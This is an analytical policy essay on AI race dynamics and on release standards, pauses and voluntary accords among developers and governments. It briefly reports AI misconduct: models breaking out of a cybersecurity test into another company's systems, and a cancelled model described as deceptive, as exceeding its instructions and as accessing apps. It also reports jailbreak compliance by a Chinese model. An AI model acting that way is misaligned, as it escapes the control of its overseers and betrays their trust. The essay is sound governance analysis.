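These accounts suggest a willingness to accept risk, but attribute it to profit and poor judgment. They are also about releases that had not happened. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

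A developer can withhold a model from release and still use it internally. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory models it never intended to release, so it was not withheld for being too dangerous. But Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

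### Governments and the language of racing

The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Earlier that year, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Such statements show that both governments care a great deal about who leads, but not that any official recognised a particular danger and accepted it because of a rival. Vance's remark suggests that he thought people were exaggerating the danger, and someone who believes that has little reason to wait even without a competitor. China could pursue its goal of leading either quickly or carefully.

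Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a neck-and-neck race would press American and Chinese companies to release models faster, without prudent safety measures. It also predicts that governments would hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". It proposes that the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly by tightening controls on chip exports and partly by stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones.

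The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, since a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful. But their model treats the size of the lead as fixed, whereas a campaign to widen it could give Chinese leaders a reason to hurry. The paper making this argument is also a prediction from a company that would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind. It is much better evidence of how one developer thinks about the race than of why governments have accepted any particular risk.

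The paper also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety evaluations by 2025. In one test by a US government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results are weak evidence of motive, because a developer might neglect safeguards to catch up with a rival, to save money or because it does not take the danger seriously. They could still affect American decisions, because officials who believe that a Chinese system would be dangerous anyway have less to gain from making their own country wait.

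A dispute in early 2026 shows why a developer might expect that refusing alone would lose it business without preventing the use it objected to. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI said that it had agreed to supply models for use on classified networks. The company says that it has many of the same worries about safety as Anthropic, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use and surveillance. However, the pressure on Anthropic came from a customer, and the dispute was about how the government could use AI. It is not an example of a developer deploying a system that it believed might escape control.

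American officials have also been willing to slow companies down. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that by June 2026, investors and executives were complaining about the government's case-by-case decisions on access to frontier models. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says that US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, after several companies disclosed security incidents. Neither development would be easy to explain if everyone in Washington treated any delay as defeat.

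### OpenAI's decisions to slow down

The clearest evidence against the view that rivalry alone explains why developers accept risk comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, some of its models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

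OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

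Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not do the same. It said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In September, OpenAI went further, confirming that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests. Her reasons, as summarised in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), were that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

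These decisions show that competition does not force developers to release whatever they have built. Competition could still raise the level of risk they accept. If OpenAI would tolerate a 5 per cent risk without rivals and a 15 per cent risk with them, it would still cancel a model it thought carried a 20 per cent risk. The cancellation shows that OpenAI has a limit, but not how much lower that limit would be without competitors.

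Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may also have cost OpenAI less than it first appears, and may even have served its commercial interests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. Its customers therefore already had new products, although people expected the cancelled model to be much better at working without human help. A model that deceives its users is also less useful to them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. A serious public failure then could have been very expensive.

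New evidence of danger seems to have mattered more than any change in rivals' behaviour, both to OpenAI in August and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident, although his rivals had become no less threatening.

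Still, both companies have done less alone than they say they want everyone to do together. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Anthropic's only unilateral commitment in his pacing plan is to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, while its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes slowing development through collective action among companies, backed by government measures that change their incentives. This gap could exist because rivalry limits the companies' restraint, or because they find it easier to endorse a shared sacrifice than to make one.

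### Other explanations

Dave Karpf, a critic who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that the regulations Amodei proposes would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they became inconvenient.

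Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he describes the industry as a race for market share and investors' money. Unlike Amodei, he does not trust the companies to design the solution. He would rather see governments enforce rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

Going public does not show whether profit or rivalry matters more to Anthropic, because the money it raises could also help it keep up with competitors. The two motives are hard to tell apart in a commercial race, but an agreement to slow down would make this somewhat easier. If all developers slowed down together, none would lose customers to a faster rival, but all would wait longer for revenue from better models. A company that mainly feared its rivals would welcome the agreement, while one that mainly wanted the revenue would still be tempted to go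 ahead.

The expected benefits of AI are also a reason to hurry, even without a rival. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who thinks each year of delay means many preventable deaths may reasonably accept some risk to avoid delay. Amodei himself concludes that the safety gained from slowing down justifies the delay, but others who share his hopes could disagree.

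Some decision-makers may think the risk is low. The employees who told Mills that their executives were out of touch were describing this kind of error. The different responses of OpenAI and Anthropic in August could be another example, but the companies had different models and safeguards, so both may have judged their own risks correctly. Executives who go ahead because they underestimate the danger have not knowingly accepted it, even if better-informed employees think it is obvious.

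There is less evidence that developers accept risk because they distrust regulators. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios in June that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that companies could game the benchmarks on which regulation relies. Neither man was explaining why anyone had deployed a dangerous system, but distrust like this could lead a company to resist a limit it would otherwise accept, or to doubt that a regulator would restrain its competitors equally.

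### How other motives weaken the remedy

The evidence suggests that rivalry influences how much risk developers say they will accept, but it is rarely the only influence. No public case clearly shows a developer deploying a system it considered dangerously misaligned because of a rival.

With the values used earlier, the programme head's threshold is 0.60 if her rival is certain to go first and 0.05 if an agreement makes it certain to hold back. Now suppose that waiting also means lost profits or delayed cures, a loss equal to a quarter of the value of the best outcome. When the rival holds back, waiting is then worth 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70, and her threshold rises to 0.30.

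An agreement would still halve the risk she is willing to take, which could prevent some very dangerous deployments. But she would approve the system with a one in ten chance of escaping control even if she trusted her rival completely. To change that decision, the agreement would also have to impose an expected penalty worth more than 0.20 to her, or compensate her for waiting.

If she underestimates the risk, reassurance may achieve nothing. For example, if the true risk is 20 per cent but she believes it is 2 per cent, she will deploy even when her threshold is at its lowest, 5 per cent. A rule requiring someone else to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough would help.

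Much of the evidence about companies concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American, so US law could restrain them without a treaty if the government were willing to pass and enforce it. An international agreement becomes necessary where foreign developers are close competitors, or where a government refuses to regulate its own companies for fear of helping another country. In the second case, the agreement would remove the government's reason for refusing, but it would still have to regulate its companies because they would still profit from taking the risk.

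## Common standards for release

The least demanding agreement rivals could make is a release standard, a common rule on what a developer must show about a system before deploying it. Each party could keep building as fast as it liked. The programme head could sign without leaving the race, as long as she accepted that her system might not meet the standard.

### The parts of a standard

A release standard needs a threshold. This can be a level of risk that a system must not exceed, such as a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, or a capability that requires the developer to have certain safeguards in place, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. People care about risk, but nobody can measure the chance that a new kind of system will escape control the way an engineer measures the strength of a beam. Capabilities are easier to check, though someone still has to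 judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

Even if a standard limits the risk from each system, the total risk grows as developers deploy more of them. If they deploy ten systems, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 40 per cent.

The parties also need a common test. Two companies could accept the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions about the same system if one tested it for a day and the other for two months. The developer, an evaluator it hires, or a government body could run the test.

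Disclosing a test result to rivals matters as much as choosing who produces it. In the formula for the acceptance threshold, r is the programme head's own estimate of the danger from her rival's system. Even a good test cannot change that estimate if only the rival's board sees the result.

Finally, the parties have to agree on what happens when a system fails to meet the standard. The developer might have to keep it switched off until it passes, pay a penalty, or merely try to fix the fault.

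### What a standard changes in the decision to deploy

Suppose the two rival programmes agree never to deploy a system with more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The agreement caps the risk that the programme head may impose, whatever she would prefer. If she trusts the rival to comply, the agreement also lowers r from 0.2 to 0.05.

The lower r changes her preferences surprisingly little. With the rival still certain to go first and W at 0.5, her acceptance threshold is r + 0.5(1 − r), which falls from 0.60 to 0.525. Even a perfectly safe rival system would leave it at 0.50, because she would still mind losing. Deploying her one-in-ten system is worth 0.90 to her, while waiting was worth 0.40 before the agreement and is worth 0.475 after it, so she keeps most of her incentive to deploy. Most of the restraint therefore has to come from the cap, and somebody has to enforce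 it against her wishes.

The less she minds losing, the more a safer rival reassures her, so a common standard reassures friendly competitors far more than hostile states. If W were 0.1, as it might be between two companies whose leaders could accept each other's success, the same cut in r would lower her threshold from 0.28 to 0.145. If W were 1, the cut would make no difference, because she would consider the rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

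These figures assume that the rival can pass the test and go first. If the rival's system might also fail, the standard lowers q as well. Her threshold drops to about 0.29 if the rival has an even chance of failing, and to 0.05 if the rival is certain to fail. A strict standard that neither side can yet meet works much like an agreement to pause, provided each side expects the other to wait after failing the test.

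### Seoul, Washington and Paris

Companies have signed several voluntary standards that contain some of these parts. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a framework explaining how it would keep risks below that point. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

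As written, this was a release standard with a real consequence for failure, but each company chose its own thresholds and tests, and nobody had the authority to rule that a company had broken its commitment. OpenAI added a clause allowing weaker safeguards after a rival's release, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Each company could make its change by editing its own document.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an American arrangement, but it covers several of the world's leading developers and could serve as a model for an international one. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should set up four layers of oversight:

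- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

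The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic analysis of the accord and the race it is meant to govern, Gan (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and no duty to publish audit results.

Most of this oversight concerns the controls, and the accord sets no common threshold for the model itself. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring had worked perfectly and had found a dangerous model. The board would then have to make sure the company dealt with the problem, but the company would decide what counted as dealing with it.

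Six weeks later, on 9 November, French President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and the declaration remained open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

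The Paris signatories named misalignment and loss of control among the risks they want to manage. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. This last commitment covers more of a company's work than many release rules do, but it does not establish when a developer must shut a model down.

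| | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Each company sets its own | None in common | None in common; companies will follow standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Test | Each company chooses | Each company chooses, with regular meetings on best practice | A common framework, still to come |
| Who runs it | The company, with outsiders where it sees fit | Company staff, then an external auditor | The company, with independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
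| Who sees the result | The public, except for sensitive details | The board committee | The public, except for sensitive details |
| What follows a failure | The company promises not to deploy | The company fixes the problem | Developers must be able to shut the model down |

The oldest of the three has the strongest promise about what happens if a system fails. The two newer ones add outside auditors, board oversight and plans for shared methods, but neither contains a promise to hold back a system that fails.

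### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. An outside evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before its release sees little of its development. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training, find out what staff already use it for, and ask why a worrying test result disappeared from the final report.

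*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US legislation, takes the same idea from other industries. The Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built, and federal examiners oversee large banks and nuclear plants. In AI, according to the proposal, outside researchers usually step in after something has gone wrong.

Anthropic has begun to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and outlines a law based on five principles. Three of them would help build a release standard by requiring developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Of the other two, one would limit how fast AI can improve itself and the other would pace the frontier as a whole.

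He also writes that the White House Accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose, because an auditor could satisfy the accord by occasionally visiting a company to inspect its controls, without an employee's access.

Embedded evaluators would fill two of the gaps in the table by learning about internal use and seeing results that a company might prefer to withhold. They would still need a threshold to apply and the power to stop a deployment. A bank examiner's authority comes from the government, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in. Evaluators could also lose their independence from colleagues they see every day. A foreign rival would be reassured by an evaluator's report only to the extent that it trusted the evaluator, and the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on someone an American company had chosen.

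### Why the accord might not slow the race

Gan uses a model to estimate what the accord could achieve. In it, three companies race through the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each decides how much computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A company that devotes more finishes sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

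A company will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period, and calls the reduction that a company requires its hurdle:

hurdle = Nd + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, and d is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much they prefer earlier rewards. π is the prize's share of everything they could gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize. In the main example, N is 3, d is 0.0025, π is 0.5 and κ is 0.075, so the hurdle is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083.

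If one rule set the pace for all three companies, none could gain or lose a lead, and the rule would take account of the danger to all of them. The hurdle would then be just d, or 0.0025, 33 times lower. Compared with racing, a common rule lengthens the period from 18 to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent.

The accord does not change the formula, so the companies have as much reason to hurry as before. Its audits might still lead them to work harder on safety. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the companies did not respond to the lower danger by also putting more computing power into research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4 per cent.

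These percentages depend on Gan's starting risk of 75 per cent, which he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. The accord's failure to slow the race follows almost directly from the model's design, because companies choose only their research spending and the accord does not limit it. The more informative result is that faster research would partly undo a large increase in safety work.

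Gan also assumes that companies never face a test that could stop them from deploying. That assumption fits the accord, which has no such test, but a binding release standard might work better. A company that rushed ahead with an unsafe system would have to wait until it passed, so it would gain less from rushing. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes such a standard, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group estimates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. This estimate, which Gan uses as an input, is an informed guess, but it suggests that the power to refuse deployment could matter more than any number of audits.

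In the model, companies hurry both because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it before correcting the companies' disregard for others, but 39 per cent if he removes it afterwards. The average is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent in the milder scenario. Reassuring companies about their rivals can therefore solve only part of the problem, even when those companies have a great deal to lose. Gan leaves out the losses of everyone outside the industry, and including them would make the companies' disregard for others matter more.

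Only a radical kind of openness could remove both reasons. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals. The shared repository planned in Paris is for evaluation methods and results, so it would leave each company's lead intact.

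### When voluntary commitments hold

A company that promised to slow to the pace of Gan's common rule would gain by breaking its promise. If it were the only company to keep the promise, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry would get about a quarter of the safety benefit of a rule that bound everyone.

In earlier simulations of a development race, Han and colleagues found a middle range of risk where developers need outside pressure. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022) uses the same kind of simulation to compare two ways of applying that pressure. In one, a regulator punishes all unsafe development. This helps when the danger is high, but when it is low the regulator also suppresses risks that were worth taking. In the other, developers choose whether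 to commit to safety, and only those who break their commitment face a penalty. This second approach produced good outcomes in all the short races they examined.

The agreement has to penalize developers who break their promises. Otherwise, a careless developer can sign, benefit from the trust of those who keep their word, and cut corners anyway. Developers also have better reason to believe each other's promises when they can punish false ones. The result offers some support for voluntary agreements, but not for the existing ones, which impose no penalty on companies that join and cheat. A developer that declines to sign also escapes the penalty, and this model, like the earlier one, ignores harm to people outside the race.

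### Where weak standards fail

Vague thresholds let a developer interpret them so that its own system passes. The Paris signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but they leave national authorities to set or recognise those standards, and some authorities have no standards. Suppose two companies each find that a new agent breaks out of its test environment in 3 per cent of trials. One could delay its agent for months and the other could deploy the next day, and both could claim to have followed a rigorous standard.

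*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that US agencies define levels of danger for AI, similar to the hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The levels would account for the danger of losing control of AI, and each would have required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. An international standard would need similar levels, and governments would have to agree on how to classify their own most secret systems.

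A standard for release leaves a gap for internal use. The programme head could withhold a system that failed the test from the public and still use it to design its successor. The wording of the White House Accord covers training and deployment, and the Paris Call mentions internal use, but neither requires a developer to pass a test before using a system internally. An agreement could close this gap by requiring the test before a system gets access to code, computing power or other AI systems. Developers would then have to admit evaluators much earlier and reveal their most valuable secrets to them.

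Rivals outside the agreement can still take as much risk as they did before. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris. No Chinese developer signed the White House Accord either. If three developers each deploy a system with an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49 per cent. If two of them adopt a standard that limits this chance to 5 per cent per system, the overall chance falls to 28 per cent, and most of the remaining risk comes from the third developer. If all three adopt it, the overall chance falls to 14 per cent.

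The outsider also puts pressure on the signatories. As long as the programme head expects a careless rival to go first, her acceptance threshold stays at 0.60, while the standard requires her to stop at 0.05. She would look for a way out of the agreement, perhaps through a provision like OpenAI's competitor clause.

Even among signatories, the result depends on who chooses the evaluator. An auditor that fails a client's model may lose the client, and a company that dislikes one auditor's methods can hire another. Both the accord and the Paris Call leave this choice to the company, and the Paris Call allows outside evaluation to follow "existing practices and arrangements". A common body could assign evaluators and pay them from a fee that all developers share. It would still have to find people who understand frontier systems and have no stake in the companies that build them.

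### The case for starting with a weak standard

Many people defend weak standards as a first step. An inspectorate can begin work on the day a treaty takes effect only if it already has trained evaluators and an agreed definition of an incident. The Paris signatories plan to align how they classify incidents, warn one another about serious ones and offer confidential channels to whistleblowers, all of which a stricter agreement would also need.

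The history since Seoul gives this argument some support. Companies published the safety frameworks they had promised, and in 2025, less than two years after the Seoul commitments, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish one. California might have legislated without those commitments, but its lawmakers could draw on documents that companies had already written. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying the law to influence AI governance around the world.

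The White House Accord could develop in the same way, since its signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers the accord a positive step, though he would like it to lead to an industry-run standard.

Amodei describes another way for good practice to spread, a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, and the strategy seems most likely to work for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice. Holding back a finished model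 for a year is a much larger sacrifice than giving an evaluator access.

A weak standard can also take the place of a stronger one. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation after the accord, and Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that can point to an accord with the president may find it easier to argue that they need no law. Anthropic's pledge to pause weakened as its models became more powerful, which is the opposite of what defenders of a gradual approach expect.

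So far, the newer agreements have not consistently built on the older ones. The Paris Call added the publication of findings and shutdown mechanisms for internal use, but four of the six companies behind the White House Accord (Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) were not among its listed signatories. In December, Google and Nvidia joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in signing the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI.

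## Agreements to slow or pause development together

Under a release standard, each developer can still build as fast as it likes. Rivals who want more protection can agree to slow, cap or pause development itself, so that neither gets close to deploying a dangerous system while the other holds back.

### How restraint lowers the acceptance threshold

Mutual restraint works mainly on q, the chance that the rival goes first. With the values used earlier (W at 0.5, r at 0.2 and s at 0.05), the programme head's threshold simplifies to:

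p* = 0.05 + 0.55q

If she is certain the rival will go first, q is 1 and her threshold is 0.60. Suppose the two governments then agree to pause, and she thinks there is an even chance the rival will keep its word. That halves q to 0.5 and lowers her threshold to 0.325. The release standard, which made the rival's system four times as safe, lowered it only to 0.525.

An agreement that a developer half trusts would stop her from deploying a system with a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but she would still deploy one with a 10 per cent chance. An agreement between rivals who doubt each other can therefore prevent the most reckless deployments, but many dangerous ones would still go ahead.

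A pause also gives her own programme more time to work on safety, which lowers s. This makes the system she eventually deploys safer, but she is hardly more willing to wait for it. If q is 0.5 and s falls from 0.05 to 0.01, her threshold falls only from 0.325 to 0.305.

### When rivals would keep to a safe pace

How much an agreement lowers q depends on whether the rival has reason to keep it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

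In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (top speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, slower than top speed. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster could happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

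A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a lower rate β. Both firms therefore earn more if both advance than if neither does, but each earns most by advancing alone.

What the firms do depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing forever worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risk. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

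lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. If both firms race, each benefits from its own extra progress and suffers from its rival's, so the lower cutoff measures what they gain by racing together. The upper cutoff measures the larger sacrifice a firm makes by slowing down alone, since it gives up the benefit of its own extra progress and still suffers from its rival's.

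In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. They would not want an agreement to slow down even if they trusted each other completely, because racing together is more profitable despite the danger.

If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race. An agreement could do the most good in this trust dilemma, by changing what the firms expect. At a hazard of 0.9, two equally capable firms at the safety threshold would each get about 0.40 per unit of initial profit by pacing forever, but only 0.345 by racing.

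Neither firm can secure the better outcome alone. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The firm that slowed down gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have had from racing throughout, and this loss of less than 2 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

When the hazard exceeds 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed.

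These firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about everyone else's losses. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the public may badly want the firms to slow down even though neither firm wants to, so a voluntary agreement between them would not help.

Pacing also demands more from the leader than from the follower. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader chooses when to stop and wait for the follower, which develops at top speed until it catches up. The two then advance together, only as fast as safety improves. A leader already far above the safety threshold will not agree to this, because it would have to give up a long period of growth while its existing systems remained dangerous. Rivals who intend to slow down therefore have a better chance of doing so before their systems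 are far above the threshold.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm then gains less speed by racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when risk grows in proportion to how far the leader is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost top speed. Each side therefore still needs to believe that the other will slow down.

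### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A firm can then break its promise and race for that whole period before its rival responds. The rival may start racing as soon as it finds out, but by then the firm that cheated has a lasting lead.

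If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms will not pace, no matter how quickly hidden progress is discovered. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can pace no matter how long discovery takes. If it is between the two and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough.

How long firms can take to detect cheating depends heavily on the danger. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula allows a delay about seven times as long as it does with a hazard of 0.6. At 0.9, the race that would follow the discovery of cheating is so dangerous that a cheat has little to gain from a head start. At the more moderate hazard of 0.6, a head start is worth more, so the firms need more openness to detect cheating much sooner.

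Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through embedded evaluators. This is a stronger case for such evaluators than the one based on release standards. An evaluator who reports how capable a company's unreleased models are could help keep the company's rivals from racing, even if the evaluator can't block a release.

### How much danger a pause could remove

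Even if rivals could sustain a pause, we would still need to know how much safer it would make them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates this by adapting the model Gan used for the White House Accord to two countries, a leader and a follower.

As in the earlier model, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

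Using a powerful system creates some danger, and training a stronger one with unknown properties creates more. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger for every later system. The leader normally uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable, and during a pause it moves that half to safety research. The follower is less careful and learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate.

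Gan again takes his starting risk from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a leader racing at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding the follower's system raises the chance to 80 per cent. The simulations give these chances of a catastrophe in either country:

| What the countries do | If the first to finish ends both dangers | If both programmes run to completion |
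|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If both countries pause for only 12 months, the chance is 27 per cent on the more favourable assumption, only slightly below the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of an agreement in this model is that the pause can last longer. A leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead, but two countries that pause together can continue for 24 months, or for 36 months, which lowers the chance to about 2 per cent.

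The low percentages depend on Gan's stated assumption that the first country to finish makes both countries safe, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. If the follower's programme still runs to completion after a 24-month mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent. That is still lower than the comparable 99 per cent for racing, but most of the pause's apparent benefit disappears.

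The difference comes from the follower's weaker safety research. Under Gan's formulas, two years of intensive work during the pause make the leader's later systems about 1 per cent as dangerous as they would otherwise have been at the same capability, and the follower's 36 per cent as dangerous. An agreement that paused both programmes and then let each proceed with its own level of care would not remove the remaining danger from the follower's systems.

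Sharing safety research could reduce the chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and both programmes run to completion, that chance is 94 per cent. It falls to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate, or to 47 per cent if the follower keeps its own slower programme but also adopts half of what the leader learns.

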